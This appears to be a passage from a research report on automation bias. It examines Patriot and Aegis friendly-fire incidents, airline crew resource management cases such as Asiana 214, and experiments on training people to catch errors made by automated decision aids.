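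Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he warns against putting much of the blame on the operators. He traces their behaviour to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. In his view, an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

The Defense Science Board focused on the crews' equipment and the information they received. The electronic system that lets aircraft identify themselves as friendly had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also received little usable data from other radars, such as those on Aegis ships and early-warning aircraft. Patriot's largely automatic operation and the crews' training to trust its software suited a heavy missile attack, but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.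 The Board recommended giving operators more control.

Given the second of these findings, better training alone could have helped only to a limited extent. A Patriot crew had one radar and, in some cases, a weak link to its battalion, so doubting a track would have been of little use without something to check it against.

### What the Army changed, and what it did not

The Defense Science Board wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", events they had not been told to expect. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, add that replaying the events of 2003 would not be enough, because crews would learn them as one more drill and the next failure would probably look different. They recommend teaching crews how reliable the system is, why it fails and which situations make failure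 likely. Crews could then decide when to trust the system and when to check it, though the researchers doubt whether even well-prepared crews could always tell.

They also wanted instructors to explain after each exercise why a decision was right or wrong, and to stop using a scenario after about three exercises with the same group, because by then trainees recognise it and play to win.

The largest change they proposed was longer training. An American officer could qualify to run a Patriot control station after about eight months, and an enlisted operator after about nine. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months for the equivalent post, then had to take regular practical exams, and failing one meant automatic removal from alert duty. US civilian air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months to qualify. The Israeli figure includes ordinary service in a unit, and the researchers did not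 compare error rates. The comparison shows that other organisations consider such work harder to learn, but not how many shootdowns longer training would prevent.

The Army tried several of the proposals:

- A control setting called Weapon Safe replaced the improvised use of standby. With it on, Patriot cannot fire until an operator explicitly consents.
- The Army tested a larger coordination centre at battalion headquarters, having accepted that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone.
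- Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the course and taught trainees how to query the system about its classifications.
- One operational unit took part in a demonstration of "deliberate practice", in which an expert closely supervises trainees and corrects them as they work.

*Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the demonstration went well. Units could then acquire the training equipment used in it, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

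For an earlier trial, the Army prepared a unit from late 2005 to mid-2006 to test new Patriot software meant to correct the problems of 2003. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews missed their performance goals. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost radar tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". Test staff repeatedly rewrote the script to work around what the crews could not do.

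Hawley gives an administrative reason why so little followed. When a test exposed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to submit a plan for fixing it before the Army would release the equipment. The evaluators could report training faults to the commands responsible for training, but could not demand a plan from them. The request to release the new software mostly left out the crews' problems.

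Hawley helped design many of these reforms and is also the main source for the claim that they were neglected, so outside confirmation matters. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not fully prepare operators for the 2006 software. The Pentagon's director of operational testing later reached a similar conclusion about another Patriot test. In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is not always right. But the Army had not lengthened training substantially, crews still left their posts before becoming proficient, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred when a test departed from its script.

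### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian boats. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. When Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on radar, the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They reported that it was descending towards the ship, and fired two missiles. They had decided to fire about four minutes after the plane first appeared.

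According to Ding's summary of the Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, Aegis gave the crew accurate data, including altitudes showing that the plane was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. A climbing track is evidence against an attack, but it doesn't identify the aircraft, so the crew still had to work out what the data meant. Writers often make the stronger claim that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues repeat this, citing a 2018 magazine article and not the Fogarty report. Their own description of Aegis also makes the claim doubtful, because it lists the identities that the system can assign to a track as "friend, unknown, or hostile", with no label for a civilian airliner.

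One of the two main explanations for why the Vincennes crew reported a descent is that they misread the display. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Some may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the plane for a shrinking altitude.

The other explanation is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number. Captain Kristen Dotterway later reconstructed how the system might have automatically changed it from 4474 to 4131, the number a nearby American ship was using for the same plane. Aegis then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received data on the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. On this account, the crew did check the track,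 but Aegis did not alert them that the airliner's number had changed.

Congress and the Navy put more weight on "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of a trained crew that expects an attack to ignore or misread evidence that does not fit. Later studies disputed this and blamed information overload and awkward displays. The explanations are compatible, since people who expect a fighter are less likely to question a report that the aircraft is diving at them.

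Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, and the crew did act against correct data from the ship's Aegis system. But this was not clearly algorithm aversion, since the crew may have thought they were following the system. Ordering them to trust Aegis more would not have helped if they had misread the altitude or asked about the wrong track. Based on its research after 1988 into decisions under stress, the Navy recommended training crews as teams and teaching them to adapt.

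### How the Army and Navy used similar automation

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles, suggest which are hostile, and can fire without a human command while an operator watches. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that the two services taught their crews opposite attitudes towards this automation.

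| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctrine** | The 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine preferred decisions by people |
| **Settings** | Automatic mode was mostly all or nothing | Crews could switch on separate rules for identifying tracks, removing false ones, alerting operators and firing |
| **Crew** | Two people in a battery's control station, often inexperienced | Several qualified officers and sailors helped to identify a track |
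| **Message about the equipment** | Trust it without question | Parts of it may be malfunctioning |
| **Certification** | Crews qualified mainly by performing drills correctly | Sailors had to qualify, but the comparison gives no standard |

The separate Aegis rules are probably the difference from Patriot that is most useful to other organisations. A captain could let the system sort tracks automatically while the crew kept the decision to fire. Patriot commanders in 2003 wanted a similar arrangement and had to improvise it by putting launchers on standby.

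Certification is the weakest part of the comparison, because without the Navy's standards nobody can say whether Aegis crews were tested better than Patriot crews or just differently. Hawley writes that Patriot training before 2003 concentrated on getting crews certified for duty and neglected the skill that the certificate was meant to represent. The Army was capable of more demanding programmes. Hawley and Mares describe one Patriot battalion's gunnery certification, which took crews through 12 stages from basic to advanced skills.

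The evidence that the Navy was sceptical of its equipment comes largely from a 1991 training manual, published three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may not show what that crew had learned. The manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty. But it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct friendly response. An airliner would give no military response. A crew can therefore distrust its equipment and still be too ready to fire, if its rules tell it to treat a doubtful contact as an enemy.

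The larger crew on the Vincennes did not prevent the mistake either. Several people reported that the plane was descending, which must have sounded like confirmation, but their agreement was weak evidence if they had all relied on the same wrong track. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk of accidents. Their comparison cannot show which is safer because it does not count the times Patriot or Aegis crews correctly overrode the machine or correctly left it alone.

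### Crew culture or software procurement?

Ding argues that this explanation starts too late, because the way the Pentagon buys software had set these crews up to fail long before they used the systems. Military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and the people who will use it test it near the end. By then, changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding expects this process to produce confusing displays, weaknesses that go undiscovered because nobody asked the users, and known weaknesses that go unfixed.

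The Aegis display on the Vincennes was confusing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the 1970s he pushed for an indicator that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it, but RCA left it out. The Navy reviewed RCA's specification on paper and then came for a single meeting of a few hours. Later tests were unrealistic. Congress's auditors found that crews could work out the direction, timing and type of a test attack in advance. The auditors had finished their interviews about Aegis testing before the shootdown, so hindsight did not influence the interviews. The Navy's 153-page investigation report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

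For Patriot, Ding points to an accident that scepticism could not have prevented. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed crews would not run the computer for that long without restarting it. This was an omission error, but the crew had no alert to question and no reason to think one was missing.

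Hawley agrees with much of this, and Ding relies on him as a witness. Like Ding, Hawley blames early design decisions, and in 2017 he described the same one-way "waterfall". They disagree about how much a better-prepared crew could have done. Ding thinks even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much in 2003, because they had too little time and information to overrule the system. Hawley doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably, but he still argues for much longer and harder training.

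Ding's argument explains why the faults existed better than it explains why they led to accidents when they did. If waterfall development was the normal way to build military software, it also produced systems that did not shoot down friendly aircraft, and Ding does not compare those systems with the ones that did. His one example of the alternative is a planning tool that the US Air Force developed with constant feedback from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the tool's programmers fixed a serious loading problem within 12 hours. As Ding acknowledges, that was a single mission, and a failure of the tool would have had different consequences from a weapon firing in error.

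The 2006 Patriot test does not settle the matter. Friendly-fire errors still occurred after the Army had changed the software, but the crews were poorly trained, and Hawley points out that such a test cannot separate the system's faults from its users'.

The fault behind the Tornado shootdown supports both Ding's account and Hawley's. Testers knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the developers did not correct the fault, as Ding's account predicts, and the Army did not warn its crews, as Hawley's predicts. Correcting the software might have taken years, but the Army could have warned its crews in an afternoon. A warning alone might not have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew really had less than ten seconds, because in that time people can carry out only a check they have already practised. Their commanders had far longer to decide when Patriot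 could fire automatically, which tracks crews should doubt and whom they should call about them.

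## Airline crews: making challenge part of the job

Airline pilots check each other's work on every flight. Crew resource management (CRM) training teaches junior crew to speak up when something looks wrong and captains to invite objections and act on them. It grew out of accidents in which somebody aboard had seen the danger. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear fault. His crew had mentioned the fuel without insisting that he act on it, and ten people died. Six months later NASA held a workshop with the airlines on the problem, and the airlines began CRM courses in the early 1980s.

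CRM began as a way to catch human mistakes, but crews now also need it to catch mistakes that involve automation. These mistakes can be harder to see. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, points out in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) that one pilot cannot easily see what the other types into the flight computer.

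### How crews check each other

Airlines assign one pilot to fly and the other to monitor. The monitoring pilot checks the flying pilot's actions against the instruments and the plan, and a first officer also monitors the captain's decisions. Objecting is therefore part of the first officer's job, which should make objections easier for the first officer to raise and for the captain to hear.

With standard callouts, the monitoring pilot doesn't have to decide in the moment how much deviation is too much, because the limits are set in advance. At 500 feet above the ground, for example, the speed, descent rate and flap and landing gear positions must all be within set limits. If any of them is not, the crew should go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again.

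Many airlines also have a rule for unanswered challenges. The monitoring pilot repeats the challenge once and, if the flying pilot still doesn't respond properly, takes control. The rule applies whether the flying pilot has silently fallen ill or is absorbed in something else, so the monitoring pilot doesn't have to work out which. It works less well when the flying pilot answers "yes" and then corrects too little.

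Some courses teach crew members to escalate a challenge in steps, such as PACE's probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A first officer worried about speed might ask what speed the captain is aiming for, then say the aircraft is ten knots slow, then say they must add power or go around, and finally take over. Starting gently protects the working relationship, but a crew with ten seconds left doesn't have time for all four steps.

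Before an approach, the flying pilot briefs the monitoring pilot on the route, the speeds and what they will do if they cannot land. The monitoring pilot can then compare the flight against that plan.

Crews practise all this in simulators. In 1993 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, recommended three stages of training: classroom teaching, repeated simulator sessions for full crews, who then watch themselves on video, and reinforcement by instructors and managers in daily flying. The FAA warned that without refresher training, attitudes tend to slip back.

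In 1994 the NTSB suggested telling the flying pilot in a simulator session to make a mistake on purpose. Otherwise, that pilot may fly perfectly and leave the monitoring pilot nothing to catch. The Board acknowledged that this might teach bad habits but thought the practice was worth the risk. Using a simulator also avoids the danger that NORAD ran into in 1979 and 1980, when test data reached live warning screens.

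Airlines also learn from mistakes that do not end in accidents. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This gives crews a reason to report errors that nobody else would have discovered.

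### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the crew's poor airspeed monitoring and late go-around among the causes. The contributing factors it lists include confusing automation, inadequate training and fatigue.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still learning the 777. He had 33.5 hours of supervised airline flying in it, according to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014). The monitoring pilot was his instructor, who commanded the flight and was teaching for the first time. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them. The glideslope, a radio signal that shows pilots the correct descent path, was out of service. Outside a simulator, the trainee had never landed a 777 without one.

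About five miles from the runway, the aircraft was 400 feet too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to a preset altitude. But he had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to go around, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

He did not expect this to affect the autothrottle, which can adjust engine power to maintain a chosen speed, but it switched to "hold" and stopped moving the levers. The display showed the new mode, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The trainee had not announced his choice of autopilot mode, and the instructor was busy with the flaps.

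The table combines the transcript from Gregor (2013), *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation*, with flight data from the Board's final report, which the pilot James Albright quotes. The target speed was 137 knots.

| Seconds before impact | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | The autothrottle stopped controlling speed | Nobody noticed |
| 51 | It was descending at over 1,500 feet a minute, against a limit of 1,000 | The observer gave the first of three warnings about the descent rate |
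| 35 | It passed 500 feet at 137 knots, still descending too fast and with idle engines | Nobody called for a go-around |
| 19 | It was well below the correct path, at 122 knots | Nobody spoke |
| 16 | It continued to slow down | The instructor said "it's low" |
| 11 | A low-speed alert sounded at 114 knots, about the last moment when a go-around could have worked | Nobody called for a go-around |
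| 7 | It was below 100 feet | The instructor said "speed" and added power |
| 2 | It was close to stalling | The instructor called for a go-around |

The observer repeated his warning about the descent rate, and the trainee answered and slowed the descent, though not to within the limit. Speaking up helped with the danger the observer had noticed, but nobody in the crew mentioned the autothrottle, because all three assumed it was working.

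The wording also mattered because "It's low" could refer to height or speed. The trainee apparently took it to mean height and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. The instructor later recalled seeing 120 knots at about that time and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working, but he did not say so. He said "speed" nine seconds later, after the last chance to go around had passed.

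The 500-foot check should have caught the problem earlier. The speed was on target only for a moment as it fell, and the descent rate and idle engines were both reasons to go around. NTSB's *Operational Factors* records that the pilots made no callout at that height. They continued the approach, which is common. Industry statistics quoted by the Board show that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Most of those landings end safely, so crews may learn that they can ignore the limit.

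*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the trainee and the instructor flying Asiana 214 each thought the other should order the go-around. The trainee had briefed a go-around altitude 45 minutes before the crash but had not mentioned who would make the decision. He told investigators that the authority belonged to the instructor (KQED). He also said that he had taken crew resource management training "frequently" (AirlineRatings, *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*).

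The trainee blamed Korean deference to seniority. Albright also blames Korean airline culture, but he thinks the other two deferred to the trainee, who had joined Asiana first. Patrick Smith, a pilot quoted by National Geographic (2013) before the investigation had finished, doubted that culture had anything to do with it. The Board did not list national culture among the causes. Its investigators suggested that the confusion had a simpler cause, Asiana's inconsistent policies on who could order a go-around. An airline can correct its policies much faster than it can change a culture. Geraghty, in *PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*, summarises 1999 research that found differences in rank affected speaking up more than gender or culture did.

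Asiana had also taught its crews too little about the automation. A captain who trained other pilots on the 777 learned only after the crash that the autothrottle did not protect against low speed in hold mode. One ground instructor had warned the trainee's class about this, but the airline did not change its manuals. Like the Patriot crews, most of these pilots did not clearly understand when they could not rely on the automation. CRM can teach pilots to voice doubts about the automation, but they must first have a reason to doubt it.

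### An accident in which the machine was right

Crew resource management (CRM) does not establish whether a crew should believe a machine or a person when they conflict. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner's automatic collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while an air traffic controller told the crew to descend. The co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The two aircraft collided, and 71 people died.

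The co-pilot had been right to speak up in favour of the machine. International rules now tell pilots to follow such a system even when a controller contradicts it. Regulators have decided in advance what crews should do when they have only seconds to act, much as the US Navy does for pilots launching from a carrier.

### How often crews fail to challenge

The NTSB's 1994 study examined 37 of the 293 accidents that large US airlines had between 1978 and 1990. These were the ones that the Board had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew (one was technically an incident). The Board used the investigation records to identify 302 crew errors. Seventy of these were failures to notice or challenge another crew member's mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the Board had already named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

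Crews were much worse at challenging errors in tactical decisions than errors in procedure. The Board recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors, but for only 11 of the 73 procedural errors. Most of the unchallenged decision errors were failures to act, such as not going around. A first officer can easily point out a switch in the wrong position, but it is harder to tell a captain that he should have changed his mind by now, because there is no obvious moment to speak up and he may still correct the problem himself.

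The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally take turns. Perhaps first officers find it harder to challenge a captain who is flying, but captains may also take the controls when conditions are bad, which would bias the figure. In 15 accidents where the Board thought such bias was least likely, the captain was flying in 13, but the Board drew no conclusion from so few cases.

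The study has two larger limits. The records did not show whether a crew member had missed the error or had seen it and kept quiet, and the two problems need different remedies. The Board also studied only flights that went wrong, so it could not count the times a challenge prevented an accident.

GAO later examined 169 accidents involving the ten largest US airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance was a partial cause in about 30% of them. In at least a third of those, or about 15 accidents (around 9% of the total), the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. Better teamwork might have prevented some of these 15, but most of the 169 accidents had other causes.

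### Speaking up and being heard

In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 airline crew members, who reported staying silent on half the occasions when they could have raised a concern. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often, and captains least often. The main reasons for silence were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. According to HuffPost, the crew members all worked for one large European airline and were contacted through company e-mail. They may have misremembered these occasions or hesitated to admit their silence through an employer's system, so the figure of one half is approximate.

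*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents. Crew members spoke up about a hazard in all but two. The paper concludes that speaking up is not enough, and that training should do more to make colleagues listen.

The two results are compatible. Bienefeld and Grote asked about individual occasions, many of them presumably minor, while Noort and colleagues studied flights in serious danger and checked whether anyone had raised a concern. Cockpit recordings also leave out any worry a pilot didn't voice, and a set of accidents excludes flights that a timely objection saved.

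It is harder to establish whether CRM training reduces accidents. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. They found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers could not tell whether it made flying safer. In the 2021 study, which used real emergencies, Noort and colleagues found that speaking up and listening had changed over the decades in a way that suggests CRM was partly effective. The change appeared only in settings with low power distance, where people are less willing to accept inequalities of power as normal. The researchers compared historical periods, so other changes in aviation may explain some of the difference.

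Accident rates have the same problem. Passenger deaths on US airlines fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, according to figures in the Board's 1994 study. Airlines introduced CRM during those years, but they also got better aircraft and equipment.

### What a command staff could copy

Military aviation adopted CRM early, and the US Navy, Army and Air Force all teach it, or a close equivalent, to aircrew. The services also keep safety investigations of aircraft accidents separate from legal ones, and can promise confidentiality to witnesses in the safety investigation. Military pilots have much the same cockpit tasks, simulators and personal stake in landing safely as airline pilots, so the methods needed little adaptation.

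Hospitals are a harder test of CRM because their teams change often and their work is less uniform. They have borrowed heavily from it, partly through a programme that the US Department of Defense helped develop. In a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators, 32% said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10% in 2005 (AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026)). The survey cannot show that training caused the increase, and most respondents still did not report speaking up.

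Challenge is harder on a command staff than in a cockpit. Pilots know the correct landing speed and can check it against an instrument, but a targeting officer has no instrument that shows whether a building is still a barracks. Pilots usually learn within minutes whether an approach was sound, while a staff may wait weeks to learn what a strike hit, or never find out. A pilot who ignores a good warning may also die with the passengers, whereas most staff officers work far from the people their mistakes could kill.

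An unnecessary go-around usually uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, so an airline can accept many of them. A mistaken challenge that delays a strike or an interception can do far more harm, so commanders cannot simply copy the airline rule that any serious deviation stops the process. They could apply it to planned strikes, where there is time to look again, and set different rules for incoming missiles.

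Interagency teams have a further difficulty because their members answer to different employers and may not know who has the authority to stop a decision. In the Asiana cockpit, two pilots from the same company were unsure who had that authority, even though they were sitting side by side. An intelligence analyst in another city is likely to be even less sure, and may not be on the call when the decision is made.

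Protected reporting would be valuable but hard to extend to strikes. Much of the evidence is secret, and a strike that kills civilians may lead to a criminal investigation, from which even the aviation system does not shield people. A staff could begin by collecting reports of wrong recommendations that somebody caught before they caused harm. Those reports would show where the software tends to fail, and officers would have less to fear from filing them.

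Staffs could adopt several cockpit habits without new technology. They could name one person to monitor each recommendation, though laboratory tests have found that a second person does not guarantee a better check. Officers could announce any change to the software's settings, as pilots should announce a change of autopilot mode. They could agree on what to check for before approval, such as a recent image and a second source, and name who may order a pause if either is missing. They could also practise exact wording, such as "The newest image is eight months old," so that a commander knows what to check. "I'm not sure about this one" would leave him guessing, as "it's low" left the Asiana trainee.

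Leaders would then have to enforce the checkpoint in routine work. Airline crews land from nearly every unstable approach. If a staff likewise approves nearly every recommendation that fails the checkpoint, officers will have little reason to expect a pause under greater pressure.

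## Experiments on habits that reduce over-reliance

Researchers could not use accident rates to separate the effect of airline crew training from that of other changes in aviation, but experiments can isolate the effect of a single habit. Researchers randomly assign some people to use the habit and others to work without it, then give both groups the same wrong recommendations. Most participants have been students, online workers or doctors, and none were choosing military targets. But the researchers knew in advance which recommendations were wrong, which military staffs seldom know.

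Many of these experiments did not count how often people rejected good recommendations, so some of the gains may come from people rejecting more recommendations overall, whether good or bad.

### Telling people that the machine can be wrong

*Automation* reports several experiments that Skitka's group at the University of Illinois ran for NASA. In one, 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six more. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

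Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. They did so even though they remembered the warning and underestimated the aid's reliability. When Skitka asked them how reliable it was, they guessed about 82%, while the true figure was 94%.

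The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked without it. But a student who always followed its advice would have scored 88.

Everyone with the aid had heard the warning, so this experiment cannot show how they would have done without it. Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, compared three kinds of instruction:

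| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 |

Only the group that learned about over-reliance did reliably better than the others. It outperformed the group with the mildest instruction by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a substantial effect, but its students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the three kinds of teaching reduced omission errors. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference. The prompt appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, so it didn't show students which ones to doubt.

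Skitka counted only events where the aid failed, so the results do not show whether the better-taught students also ignored more of its correct instructions.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Later work also suggests that specific information about errors helps. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and April 2025. In one, Kupfer and colleagues asked people to select job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who had learned about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

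General education about AI is not enough to protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower than the group with error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

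### Making people accountable for accuracy

An organisation can also tell people that they will have to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on students doing the same kind of flying task. Students made fewer omission and commission errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

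The result did not clearly carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated trips in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because working pilots already answer for their flying every day. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data. Careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

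Similarly, Kupfer and colleagues found that telling people who used their hiring dashboard about system errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not.

These results suggest that reminding officers of their responsibility for a strike will do little by itself. The questions they expect from their superiors probably matter more. If a commander reviews how many recommendations the cell processed in an hour, officers have a reason to be fast, and accountability could make them check less. Accountability could also lead them to reject good recommendations if they expect blame only for strikes that go wrong. None of the three experiments establishes how large this second effect would be.

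### Adding a second person

Skitka's experiment with 144 students also tested whether two people do better than one. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did no better than people working alone on either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, so the partners' errors were evidently not independent.

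Skitka mentions one reason to expect this: people often put in less effort when they share a task (social loafing). The multiplication problems must have distracted the co-pilots as well. Both partners were also looking at the same screen, with the same aid's instructions on it.

The experiment did not test a second person whose only job was to check, or one who worked from different evidence. The officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1980 had a separate screen and separate data. A staff that assigns a second reviewer to look at the same recommendation on the same display is much closer to the pairs in Skitka's experiment, and gets roughly the same protection as it would from one person.

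### Letting trainees see the system fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning about failures with direct experience of them. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings.

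All the students learned that the aid might fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, and an instructor told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. The others trained with an aid that never failed. Then everyone worked for 100 minutes and dealt with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

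When the aid missed its first fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to act in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail in training. With about a dozen people in each group, one student shifts each figure by eight to ten percentage points, but the gap is still too large to be explained by chance. The gap had disappeared by the second missed fault, when the warned students' error rate fell to 22% because they had now seen a failure themselves. Training with failures therefore protected people on the first failure after training, which may be fatal in a targeting cell or a missile battery.

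The protection was also narrow. Seeing missed alarms made students look at the readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute instead of 14, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses. About three-quarters of all the students carried out the wrong repair at the end, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. The Berlin researchers had found the reverse in an earlier experiment, where trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding. Trainers who want people to catch both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses apparently have to show them both.

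Students who spotted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, while those who accepted it had looked at 49%. But a fifth of those who carried out the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that some people will follow a machine even when they have contrary evidence in front of them, as these students did.

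Training people on a system's failures can lead them to underestimate it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which some people saw a system's weaknesses first and others saw its strengths first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but later underestimated what the system could do. An instructor can reduce this risk by also showing trainees where the system is reliable.

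### Planting errors in daily work

The effects of training may fade before the next real error occurs. An organisation can keep showing people failures during ordinary work by planting errors, as airport security has long done. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screening officer presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then displays a message that the threat was a test and removes the picture so that she can examine the actual bag. It also notifies her if she misses the threat.

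An airport officer mostly searches for objects herself and has no recommendation to accept or reject. But she has the same difficulty as someone reviewing a good decision-support system, because nearly everything she looks at is fine.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Most of this increase seems to occur because people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target, after many displays in which stopping early was harmless and "nothing there" was the right answer.

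Part of the effect may come from hasty button-pressing. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers take back their last answer, the extra misses disappeared. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, letting people correct their answers helped much less with images that resembled X-rayed luggage, so airports cannot rely on it.

In further experiments with simulated luggage, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that when weapons were rare, people were about as good at telling dangerous bags from safe ones but less willing to call any bag dangerous. As a result, they missed more weapons and raised fewer false alarms. Making threats seem more common should therefore help people catch more of them, but also lead to more false alarms.

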